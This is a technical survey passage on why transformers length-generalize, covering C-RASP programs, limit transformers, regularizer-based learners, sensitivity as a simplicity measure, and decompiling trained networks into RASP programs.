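On the input "baab", the first line gives 0, 0, 1, 1, because the last two positions each follow an a. The third line is true only at the last position, which holds a b and follows an a. The running count in the fourth line is therefore 0, 0, 0, 1. The answer is the value at the last position, which is true.

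Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts. RASP-L's stated rules forbade comparing two separate counts, but C-RASP allows it, so checking whether a string has more a's than b's takes one comparison. No operation tests whether a count is even. Programs can use positions only through local conditions, which concern a fixed short distance, such as "directly before", and periodic conditions, which concern a repeating cycle, such as "odd-numbered".

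### An idealized learner

The networks in the main theorem learn a separate code for each position. A network with room for 200 tokens therefore has more parameters than one with room for 100, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for both to run the same algorithm. Huang and colleagues solved this problem with the limit transformer, an imaginary network that accepts inputs of any length but stores every parameter with limited precision. Its attention score between position i and an earlier position j is

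score(i, j) = yⱼᵀKᵀQyᵢ + φ(j, i)

Here yᵢ is the list of numbers at position i, K and Q are tables of learned weights, and φ is an extra term that depends only on the positions. The theorem requires φ to depend only on the distance between the positions and to be zero beyond some fixed distance. It also requires the position codes to repeat in a cycle. A finite list of numbers then determines what the network does at every length. Every C-RASP program translates into a limit transformer of this kind, but nobody knows whether every such transformer translates into a C-RASP program.

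The learner chooses among ordinary transformers. For each length n, it considers those that have room for n tokens and use position codes in the same way wherever the input starts. It keeps the ones that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2. It then picks one whose regularizer, a penalty that steers the learner toward simpler solutions, is within 1/n of the lowest among them.

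The main result, Theorem 7, says that two statements about a task are equivalent:

- A limit transformer that meets the two requirements can perform the task.
- The penalties of the chosen networks stay below some ceiling as n grows, and beyond some value of n every chosen network is correct on all inputs up to length n.

The first statement implies the second because, if a suitable limit transformer exists, there is a correct network with a moderate penalty for every n, so the learner never has to choose one with a very high penalty. Only finitely many algorithms are possible below a given penalty. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include all these mistakes, only correct algorithms are left.

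If no suitable limit transformer exists, the penalties must grow without bound. Networks that handle longer inputs then need more layers, finer precision or larger weights. The theorem doesn't rule out that transformers sometimes generalize from n/2 to n on such a task, but Huang and colleagues show that generalization fails if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs.

### The regularizer as a measure of simplicity

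The regularizer adds up several features of a network:

- the number of layers and of attention heads
- the number of bits of precision in the parameters and the attention calculation
- the rank of the value matrices, which limits how many independent features a head can pass from one position to another
- the size of the weights and of the codes for tokens and positions
- the attention that position codes alone create, summed over all distances.

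The last term is Σ |p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|², where pⱼ is the encoding of position j and the sum runs over all layers, heads and positions. Without this term, a network could fit all the short inputs and still have strong accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

This penalty is a second candidate for what "simple" means in a transformer, and it can rank programs differently than program length does. Twenty lines of a program may fit in two layers if they can run in parallel, while a one-line comparison with a very large number may need high precision or large weights. The penalty does not directly count the network's width. Adding layers to bits is also somewhat arbitrary, since one more layer adds exactly as much to the penalty as one more bit of precision. Different weightings would probably leave the theorem intact, because it concerns what happens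 eventually, but they could change which network has the lowest penalty at a given training length.

The theorem assumes the preference for low penalties rather than deriving it from gradient descent. In real training, the number of layers and heads is fixed in advance, so training can't reduce it. Huang and colleagues offer some support for the last term, although standard training doesn't include it. When a wide network starts with random position codes, most of the products in the sum are close to zero, and training on short inputs then does little to create attention across long distances. The learner is also unrealistic because it sees every possible input up to length n/2 and fits them all perfectly.

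A preference for simplicity can also produce length generalization on tasks where transformers fail. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, recount a result that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. If a computer can list all the candidate functions in order of complexity, a learner that always returns the first one that fits the training data will find the right one, given long enough inputs. Chen and colleagues show that inputs up to length 2c − 2 are enough when the right function is a finite automaton with c states, meaning a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. Parity needs only two states, so a learner that prefers automata with few states can learn it from strings of at most two bits. A learner with the regularizer of Huang and colleagues also prefers simple solutions and differs only in what it counts as simple, but no training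 length guarantees that it will learn parity.

### Tasks inside and outside C-RASP

Because C-RASP has exact rules, Huang and colleagues could prove that some tasks have no program.

| Task | Program without positions? | Program with local or periodic positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string have more a's than b's? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the brackets balanced (one type of bracket)? | Yes | Yes |
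| Is a string of a's of even length? | No | Yes |
| Parity | No | No |
| Flip-flop (was the last letter other than e a b?) | No | No |
| Copying arbitrary strings | No | No |
| Addition of numbers of any length | No | No |

The proof for copying and addition splits the input between two people. Alice sees the first half, and Bob sees the second and has to work out everything the network computes there. A limit transformer that meets the two requirements sorts distant positions into a limited number of groups and uses only totals for each group. A total over N positions takes about log N bits to write down, so a message from Alice on the order of log N bits is enough. But a random string of N bits can't be compressed into such a short message, so Bob could not reproduce it.

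Huang and colleagues then tested whether the existence of a program predicts what trained transformers do. They used eight algorithmic tasks, mostly from Zhou and colleagues, and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. They trained the transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on inputs up to length 150. They counted an answer as correct only if the output was right at every step.

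Of the 17 languages, 13 have a C-RASP program and the other four provably have none. Networks with learned position codes generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Networks without position codes generalized when the program needed no positions. The algorithmic tasks showed the same pattern, including the contrast between copying with and without repeated tokens. Whether a C-RASP program exists predicted the results much better than circuit complexity or standard measures of regular-language complexity.

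For each task, the researchers tried training settings in order of increasing complexity until they found one that worked well at lengths up to 100, twice the training length. They had therefore selected for some length generalization before measuring it at lengths 101 to 150. As a result, the experiments don't show that a typical training run finds the general solution, but the comparison between tasks is still informative because every task got the same search.

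*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* reports a similar split. The split also appeared when networks were trained on lengths up to 200 and tested on inputs up to 500, and it held across random starting weights.

### How long the training inputs must be

Theorem 7 guarantees length generalization once the training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't specify how long. If they had to be a billion tokens long, the guarantee would have no practical value, and in experiments the task would look like one that transformers can't generalize on.

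Chen and colleagues reduced length generalization to the problem of telling pairs of functions apart. If two functions agree on every input up to length 50, no learner can distinguish them from those inputs. The training inputs must therefore be long enough to separate any two functions of the allowed complexity. They proved that choosing the simplest function that fits never needs longer inputs than that, so no other method has a better worst case. When complexity means program length, choosing the simplest function is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. But the proof works for any measure of complexity, so it gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

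| Class of functions | Measure of complexity | Training length that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, c | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP | Largest number in the program, T | On the order of T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T and the number of first-layer heads, K | T raised to a multiple of K | Chen and colleagues |
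| C-RASP that only counts up to thresholds | Program size | Exponential in the size | *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* |
| General C-RASP, two or more layers | Program size | No computable bound | *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* |

The proof of the negative result in the last row encodes polynomial equations as C-RASP programs. For example, a two-layer program can accept a string only if the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's. C-RASP can't multiply, so the program instead checks that the string contains one block of z's for each y and that each block is as long as the row of x's at the start. Combining such checks can turn any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if it spells out a solution.

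A program that rejects everything agrees with that program on every string too short to spell out a solution. If a formula could give a sufficient training length for any program size, one could check all strings up to that length and learn whether the equation has a solution. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all equations, so no such formula exists. A learner that prefers short programs would choose "reject everything" until a solution appeared in its training data, and the first solution might be extremely long.

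This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' bounds, because their two-layer programs can't include a fixed constant in a comparison. For example, they can't check that the number of open brackets is at most four.

A weaker version of C-RASP does have a computable bound. This version can count up to a threshold but can't subtract one count from another, and it matches transformers that round every calculation to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. The bound is exponential and can't be much smaller, because a one-line program can accept a string of a's only if its length is exactly n. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so adding 20 bits to the program can make the only string it accepts a million times longer.

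So we can't tell from a program's length alone how much training a network needs before it behaves like the program. These are worst cases, and many useful programs contain only small numbers. But when a network fails an experiment on a task with a short program, the reason may be that the training inputs were too short to rule out a simpler alternative. Success at three times the training length also doesn't guarantee success at thirty times. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites a 2021 study of addition by Nogueira and colleagues that is consistent with this. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers, but training on 30-digit numbers led to success on 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

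Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured complexity by the parameters of the limit transformer. For one-layer networks, the training length sufficient for generalization grows with the size of the weights, the number of different tokens, the period of the position codes and the accuracy required. The proof constructs, for any long input, a short one on which two networks behave almost as they do on the long one, so networks that agree on all short inputs must nearly agree on long ones. In the one-layer case, the short input keeps the proportions of the tokens that receive attention. Izzo, Nichani and Lee also proved a bound for two-layer networks, under smoothness conditions that exclude some C-RASP programs.

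Experiments by Izzo and colleagues show why counting the lines of a C-RASP program isn't enough to predict the necessary training length. In one task, the network had to output sin(ωr), where r is the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s, divided by their sum. Increasing ω adds no symbols to the formula, but it makes the output change faster with r, which requires larger weights. For the same training length, networks made larger errors on long inputs when ω was larger. Errors also grew with p when the task was to average every p-th token. Izzo and colleagues leave open how the necessary training length relates to program length.

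### More examples or longer examples

All these bounds assume that the learner sees every input up to some length. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) dropped that assumption and analyzed a learner without an explicit regularizer. Their "Guess & Check" learner draws weight settings at random until one fits all the training examples. It therefore favors functions with a large parameter volume, meaning that a large share of the possible weight settings compute them.

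This procedure favors simple functions. If a small network can compute a function, a larger network can contain that small network in many equivalent ways, so the function takes up more of the volume. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the smallest network that can do the task. For a fixed task, the main term of the bound on that number grows in proportion to the width of the trained network, rather than to the square of the width, as it does for a learner that may return any fitting network. This result comes closer to deriving a simplicity prior than Theorem 7 does, but it applies only to random guessing, which Henry and colleagues describe as an imperfect stand-in for part of the bias of gradient descent.

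They also found that lengthening the training examples can help far more than adding new ones. One of their tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. If the letters are random, a string of length 15 contains all of them about three times in a million, so almost no training example is positive. At length 75, about 92% of strings contain all 15 letters. In general, once the inputs are just long enough for generalization to be possible, lengthening them by a constant factor can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed.

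Experiments with ordinary gradient-based training agreed with the main predictions. Tasks that require a larger network needed more and longer examples, but the size of the network being trained had relatively little effect, less than the theory suggests. We would expect this if training finds small solutions inside large networks. But the researchers counted only runs that fit the training data perfectly, and the bounds contain constants too large to give realistic estimates for any particular model. The theory also covers only fixed-precision networks, which can't determine whether a long string has more a's than b's, although C-RASP can.

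### Inputs with new symbols

C-RASP assumes a fixed list of tokens, but longer problems often contain new names as well as more steps. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) handles new names by extending the language to C\*-RASP, which adds an operation that checks whether the symbols near one position match those near another, whatever those symbols are. It can check, for example, that the ball a robot picks up is the same ball that an earlier step put in the room. Using a simplified regularizer, the paper proves a counterpart of Theorem 7 in which both input length and the number of symbols grow. Parity and flip-flop still have no program in C\*-RASP.

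The researchers applied this to checking whether a plan, a list of actions, reaches its goal. In one of their examples, actions add balls of some color to a bag or remove them. If the rules allow adding a color only when it is absent and removing it only when it is present, additions and removals must alternate, so a program can tell whether red is in the bag by comparing the two counts. If the rules also allow actions that have no effect, such as removing red from a bag that has none, comparing the counts is not enough. The program has to find the last action that involved red, which is the flip-flop problem.

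Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high under the strict rules and fell with plan length under the loose ones. The contrast was sharper in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light in a five-by-five grid switches it and its neighbors on or off. The networks did no better than chance on longer plans when there was one press action per light, whose effect depended on the current state, but they generalized perfectly when there was a separate action for every combination of nearby lights, even though this made the list of actions much longer. Since only the way the game was written down had changed, a measure of simplicity for transformers has to apply to a task in a particular format.

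### Written reasoning

Other researchers had proved that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* shows that length generalization is much harder to guarantee. If the reasoning uses a fixed set of tokens and a C-RASP program can produce each step, the whole procedure can only decide problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Transformers that answer without written steps are already limited to this class. For any problem outside it, the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues will keep failing at some longer lengths, however long the training examples get.

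Simulating a general computer is difficult for the network because of two operations. It has to find a particular memory cell, which amounts to copying from an arbitrary position, and it has to find the most recent value written there, which is the flip-flop problem again. The researchers solved the first problem by giving every cell its own name, or "signpost", from a list that grows with the input, much like the index hints of Zhou and colleagues. They solved the second by recording changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0, and the reasoning contains more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1. The network only has to compare counts, as it does when checking plans under strict rules. With both techniques, C\*-RASP programs can simulate any computation, and the length of the written reasoning grows only in proportion to the computation's running time.

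A suitable format is enough for parity, without signposts. For the input 1101, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. In experiments with 25-million-parameter transformers trained from scratch, this format worked at twice the training length, while a more obvious way of writing the steps failed. On a harder task, tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts alone extended good performance to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved it further.

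The same devices helped three open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters through prompts alone. Using numbers as signposts generally improved their accuracy on longer problems. The models were also better at giving the final value of a variable in a piece of code when comments recorded each change, even though they had to answer without writing any steps. These gains fit the theory, but they don't show that the models run C\*-RASP programs, since clearer labels could help for other reasons. The proof uses an infinite supply of signposts, but a model that can read N tokens at a time needs only about N/2 of them. How to make gradient descent find these general procedures reliably is still an open question.

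## The preference for functions that change little when inputs change

The learners in the previous section favor simple networks by definition. To find out what real transformers favor, researchers need a measure of simplicity they can calculate for any network, and program length can't be calculated that way. Several groups have instead used sensitivity, which measures how often a function's output changes when one bit of its input changes. They can estimate it by flipping bits and recording the output, without choosing a programming language or knowing how the network works internally.

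### Sensitivity and four examples

Take a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer for every string of n bits. Its sensitivity at an input x is the number of bits that would change the answer if you flipped them one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of positions i where flipping bit i of x changes f(x))

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The function that returns the first bit of the input has a sensitivity of 1 at every input.

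Other functions are sensitive at some inputs and not at others. Majority outputs 1 when there are more 1s than 0s, so flipping one bit can change the output only when the count is nearly tied. With 20 bits, an input with ten 1s has sensitivity 10, since turning any of its 0s into a 1 changes the output. An input with eleven 1s has sensitivity 11, and all other inputs have sensitivity 0. AND, which outputs 1 only when every bit is 1, has sensitivity 20 at the input of all 1s and sensitivity 1 at the 20 inputs with a single 0. These add up to 40, so the average over about a million inputs is about 0.00004.

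| Function of 20 bits | Average sensitivity | Range | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 20 | 20 everywhere | None |
| Majority | About 3.5 | 0 to 11 | About 66% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 everywhere | None |
| AND | About 0.00004 | 0 to 20 | All but 21 |

If a coin toss decided a function's output for each 20-bit input, its average sensitivity would be about 10, because flipping any one bit would change the output about half the time. The average sensitivity of the majority function grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits.

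### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues gave early evidence that transformers favor low sensitivity. They compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly the widely used LSTM (long short-term memory network).

The researchers first examined untrained networks. Sampling many networks with random weights shows which functions have a large parameter volume. When the weights were drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, the transformers' average sensitivities clustered near zero, while those of the LSTMs were much higher. Even transformers with 12 layers tended to be less sensitive than recurrent networks with one. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both types had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

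For example, among 10 million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed parity on five bits, but none of 10 million random transformers did. Picking at random from the roughly 4.3 billion yes-or-no functions of five bits would almost never produce parity.

The researchers then trained both transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Because random labels follow no rule, a network's outputs on other strings reveal its own bias. Both types learned functions of low sensitivity first and more sensitive ones later. By the time they fit all the labels, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

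On tasks with a real rule, which architecture did better depended on how many bits the rule used. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. But when the answer was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, transformers learned the rule from 30,000 examples, while LSTMs memorized the examples and did little better than chance on new ones. Transformers still learned the four-bit rule when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

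The sensitivities of these two tasks are 40 and 4, so we would expect the reversal if transformers have a bias toward low sensitivity. But Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on the second task. They also report two results against their hypothesis. On similar tasks with inputs of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well. When they trained both types to judge whether film reviews were positive, the transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Since ordinary text also varies in length, these results make it uncertain how far the difference between the architectures extends to language.

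### Why sensitive functions need fragile weights

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traced the bias to the transformer's design. Attention averages information over positions, so when it spreads over n positions, one bit contributes only about 1/n to the result. But flipping any one bit reverses the answer in parity, so some later step has to magnify a very small difference.

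Layer normalization can do this. It is a standard step that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the numbers are almost equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it makes small differences large. Hahn and Rofin call this magnification "blowup" and prove that

C · E[blowup²] ≥ s(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here E is the average over inputs, C grows with the size of the weights and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. For parity, s(f) is n, so the right-hand side grows roughly with the square root of n. Longer inputs therefore require larger weights or more blowup. For majority and first bit, the right-hand side doesn't grow, so the formula doesn't require either to increase with input length.

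A network that depends on blowup is fragile because a small change to its weights moves the nearly equal numbers apart, which raises the standard deviation and removes the magnification. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the network's output after a small random change to its weights. They prove that for a network with outputs of −1 and 1, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about s(f)/n, however small the change to the weights. For parity, s(f)/n is 1, which equals the squared change if the network's output dropped to 0 on every input.

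This fragility helps explain why random networks rarely compute sensitive functions, since fragile solutions occupy little parameter volume. If training tends to end at solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, as some evidence suggests, then trained networks should also have low sensitivity. Fragility also helps explain why a network very close to a correct solution for parity still fails once the inputs are long enough.

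Their experiments support this account at short lengths. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and kept those that learned the task. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but for majority and first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the network's error dropped.

Another experiment more directly addresses which solution training selects. The researchers generated random functions of 10 bits and trained a transformer on part of each one. The transformer's answers to the remaining inputs formed a less sensitive function than the original. They then trained new transformers on both functions in full. The networks that computed the less sensitive function were also less sharp, as the theory predicts.

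The theory also helps explain why writing out intermediate steps makes parity easier. When the network writes a running answer, each step depends on only two bits, so its sensitivity stays low however long the input is. Sharpness remained low even at about 300 bits.

Hahn and Rofin's proof shows which solutions are fragile, but it doesn't establish that gradient descent avoids them. It also covers only encoders, which are transformers in which every position can draw on every other. Bhattamishra and colleagues used encoders too, but the RASP-L experiments used decoders, in which positions draw only on earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have the same limits.

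### Functions with zero parameter volume

The average can hide a lot, since majority has a higher average sensitivity than first bit but is completely insensitive at most inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore studied how sensitivity is distributed over inputs. They proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has inputs of sensitivity 0 at every length beyond some point. For a network of width D with L layers, where width means how many numbers represent each token, the number of such inputs at length N is at least

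N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

Parity and first bit have no inputs of sensitivity 0 at any length. The weight settings that compute either function at all lengths therefore occupy zero volume in parameter space, so a random draw will almost surely miss them.

The proof starts from the fact that one bit's influence shrinks as the input gets longer unless layer normalization magnifies it enough. That requires numbers to be almost equal, which happens only in a small part of the space of possible weights. For almost all settings, one flip eventually changes the output by too little to move it from a clear yes to a clear no. (Kövér and colleagues require a fixed gap between the two.)

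A transformer cannot compute the first-bit function at every input length with the same weights, even though it only has to attend to one position. Fixed weights keep attention scores within fixed limits, so the first position's share of attention shrinks as the input gets longer. Hahn and Rofin note that earlier constructions avoided this by letting the scores grow with the logarithm of the input length.

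Random transformers compute low-sensitivity functions more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Kövér and colleagues compared them with a function that assigns each input a random answer. An input to such a function has sensitivity 0 only if all N of its neighbors have the same answer as it does, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ. There are 2ᴺ inputs, so on average one of them has sensitivity 0, and the chance that there is at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. For a random transformer and long enough inputs, that chance is 1. These probabilities understate the difference in how many low-sensitivity inputs there are. In the experiments with 100-bit inputs, random transformers had sensitivity at or near 0 on the vast majority of inputs.

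The theorem is a poor guide to what transformers learn at practical lengths, however. Every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on first bit or majority learned the function perfectly at 100 bits, while those trained on parity failed. For a network with width 512 and six layers, inputs may have to be longer than 300 bits for the theorem to apply. The exponent in its formula is about 37.6, and N^37.6 is larger than the total number of N-bit strings until N exceeds 300, so the guaranteed number of insensitive inputs can't exist at shorter lengths.

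Another reason not to rely on the limit of very long inputs is that the theorem assumes layer normalization divides by exactly the standard deviation. Real networks add a small number to avoid dividing by zero, and this limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this number added, a transformer eventually fails on every non-constant function, including majority. The limit then doesn't distinguish a function that transformers learn easily from one they can't learn, so the measurements at ordinary lengths are better evidence of a bias that affects training.

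### When the bias selects the wrong function

A preference for low sensitivity helped transformers ignore wrong labels, but it can hurt when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated labels from clean strings, then flipped each input bit with some probability before training. They tested whether a network trained on the noisy strings would learn to compute the original function on clean ones.

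However, the original function may not be the best way to predict labels from noisy inputs. Suppose the function is the AND of two bits, and noise flips each bit 30% of the time. When the noisy input is 11, the chance that the clean input was also 11 is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best guess is 0, as it is for every other input. A network that predicts as accurately as possible from noisy inputs will therefore always output 0, which is wrong for a clean 11.

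The best predictor for noisy data is usually less sensitive than the original function, because it effectively takes a weighted vote among the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one. Peters and colleagues derive a formula for the predictor's average sensitivity when the original is a large random function of n bits. With 30% noise, the predictor's average sensitivity is about 0.24n, compared with 0.5n for the original.

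Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for each, the best predictor on noisy data is the function itself. Transformers did well on small versions of both. On the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even with modest noise. But on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight bits, transformers typically predicted noisy data almost as well as possible yet failed on clean inputs.

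That failure doesn't by itself show a bias toward simplicity, since any successful learner would choose the predictor that does best on its training data. Peters and colleagues therefore built a "trap" in which the original function and a much less sensitive one predict the noisy data almost equally well. Transformers moved toward the less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but because they memorized the training data.

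The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity. This enabled transformers to learn the original function, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The result is some of the best evidence that a preference for low sensitivity affects which solution training selects, because the researchers changed the preference and got a different solution. However, the reward generally failed when the simpler function was much better at predicting the noisy data. The effect also depends on fairly high noise rates, which may not occur in natural data.

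### Measuring sensitivity in language models

A word, unlike a bit, has no single opposite, so researchers have to adapt the definition of sensitivity for text. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced words in film reviews at random and measured how much the predictions changed. RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, was less sensitive and more accurate than transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch.

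Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly each token affected the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens. Only about five to ten tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence, and so together for at least half of it. The first and last tokens consistently mattered most, though every token had some effect.

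Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity doesn't explain such strong concentration, because the known theorem linking the two gives only a very loose bound. They propose noise stability instead, which measures how closely the output matches the original when all the inputs are disturbed at once. When they added a reward for stability to the training objective, networks needed about 35% less training to generalize on algorithmic tasks and about 75% less on next-token prediction. So ordinary training doesn't push toward stable functions as strongly as it could. The concentrated influence may come from the text rather than the transformer's design, since a few words in a passage often determine what follows.

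### Sensitivity and program length

The two measures of simplicity partly agree. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity. For example, if a function of 20 bits has sensitivity of at most 1 everywhere, its outputs on 211 inputs (any one input and all those within two bit flips of it) determine the rest. Specifying an arbitrary function of 20 bits requires listing more than a million outputs.

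But a function with a short program can be very sensitive. Hahn and Rofin show that parity has a simple program in the original RASP that works at every input length, but parity also has the highest possible sensitivity. For parity, sensitivity therefore predicts what transformers learn better than RASP program length does. RASP-L, which excludes the operations parity needs, predicts this as well as sensitivity does.

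For First bit, program length is a better guide to what transformers learn than one version of the sensitivity measure. The program only has to copy the value at the first position. Transformers learn the function at practical lengths, although the theorem of Kövér and colleagues rules it out for long enough inputs. Its average sensitivity is only 1, which gives no reason to expect difficulty.

Sensitivity doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right position in the input. When a network copies a string, the correct output at each step depends on only one token of the original, so sensitivity is low whether or not tokens repeat. But in the RASP-L experiments, transformers generalized to longer strings only when no token repeated.

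Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a function is easy to learn at a fixed length either. The parity of five bits out of 100 has a sensitivity of 5, and Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't get transformers to generalize well on it. As with the parity of half the bits, knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. Majority over 100 bits has a higher average sensitivity, about 8, and the transformers of Kövér and colleagues learned it perfectly.

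The AND test, in which a transformer learned the AND of all 20 bits rather than of the first 15, might seem to favor program length over rival measures. Zhou and colleagues compared RASP-L only with polynomial degree, but the sensitivities are easy to calculate from the definition:

- AND of all 20 bits: 20/2¹⁹, or about 0.00004
- AND of the first 15 bits: 15/2¹⁴, or about 0.0009

The AND of all 20 bits has lower average sensitivity because it outputs 1 for a single input, while the shorter AND outputs 1 for 32 inputs. No other yes-or-no function that fits the training data has an average as low. Any function of 20 bits that isn't constant changes its output between at least 20 pairs of neighboring inputs, and the full AND changes between exactly 20. A learner that minimized average sensitivity would therefore have learned the same function as the transformer, so the test separates RASP-L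 length from polynomial degree but not from average sensitivity.

This is surprising at first, because sensitivity and degree are closely related. Hahn and Rofin note that if you write a function as a polynomial in inputs of −1 and 1, its average sensitivity is the sum of each squared coefficient times the degree of its term. The full AND has a term of degree 20, which makes it very complex when measured by degree, but that term's coefficient is so small that it adds almost nothing to the average sensitivity.

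The result depends on averaging over all possible inputs, almost none of which appeared in training. Half the training examples were the input of all 1s, where the full AND has sensitivity 20 and the shorter one has 15. Averaged over the training examples, the sensitivities are 10.5 and 8, so the shorter AND becomes the simpler function. Zhou and colleagues also report that the result doesn't hold for plain feed-forward networks. A function's sensitivity doesn't depend on the kind of network that computes it, so if low sensitivity explains the transformer's choice, the preference for it must be weaker or work differently in feed-forward networks.

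## Programs recovered from trained transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from the outputs of transformers, and two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. A more direct test is to look for short programs inside trained networks. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) for small transformers, each trained on a single formal task, and recovered short programs from most of the networks that generalized to longer inputs. Studies of arithmetic in language models have found less tidy methods.

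### Rewriting a network as a program

The method translates a network into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a version of RASP that can match a real transformer exactly. In the original RASP, each position either selects another position or doesn't. In D-RASP, `select` gives each position a score, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights for an average, as real attention does. Elementwise operations can compute any function, and `project` turns the results into a score for each possible next token. D-RASP programs that don't use positions, round their values and meet a condition on the numbers they contain can compute exactly what C-RASP programs can.

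The exact translation is too long to read. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so information can reach a later layer by many routes. The translation gives each route its own variable, and each attention head needs a select line for every pair of variables. Each head also adds a new version of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by five. The researchers then split each feed-forward layer into separate functions of single variables, which doubles that number. The resulting translation had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

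The researchers next remove the lines that don't matter. They put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original network's. A closed gate replaces whatever passed through the connection with a constant. If the answers stay the same, the connection had no causal effect on them. Finally, the researchers try to replace each remaining function or table of numbers with a simple operation from a library, such as "select the preceding position".

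Decompilation succeeds if, on at least 90% of test inputs, the program gives the same answer as the network at every position that counted in training. The program must match the network rather than the correct answer, so it has to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

### What the programs look like

The 56-line and 16-million-line translations came from two networks trained to find the most frequent character in a string. Both shrank to the same three-line program, which averages all the tokens so far to get each character's share of the string, then predicts the character with the largest share.

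A four-line program came from a network trained on brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each step, the network must say which tokens could come next. With clearer variable names, the program is:

```
shares     = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
allowed    = elementwise(shares)
scores     = project(allowed, unchanged)
prediction = sigmoid(scores)
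```

Suppose the input so far is "aab". A start marker comes before it, so there are four tokens, and the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for a and 1/4 for b. There is always exactly one marker, so its share tells the network how much a single token counts for. The share of a exceeds the share of b by 1/4, which means that one bracket is open. The elementwise operation then applies three rules:

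- Another a can follow if the difference is less than four times the marker's share.
- A b can follow if there are more a's than b's.
- The string can end if the shares of a and b are equal.

Here an a or a b can follow, but the string can't end. The last line turns each score into a yes or no. Nothing in the researchers' library matched the elementwise operation, so they worked out the three rules by feeding it sample values.

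The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is an induction head. Zhou and colleagues had already proposed this mechanism for the task based only on how models behaved.

### Which networks could be decompiled

The networks had one, two or four layers. The researchers trained them on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150.

| Type of task | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
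|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying with only two different tokens, which also defeated the transformers of Zhou and colleagues.

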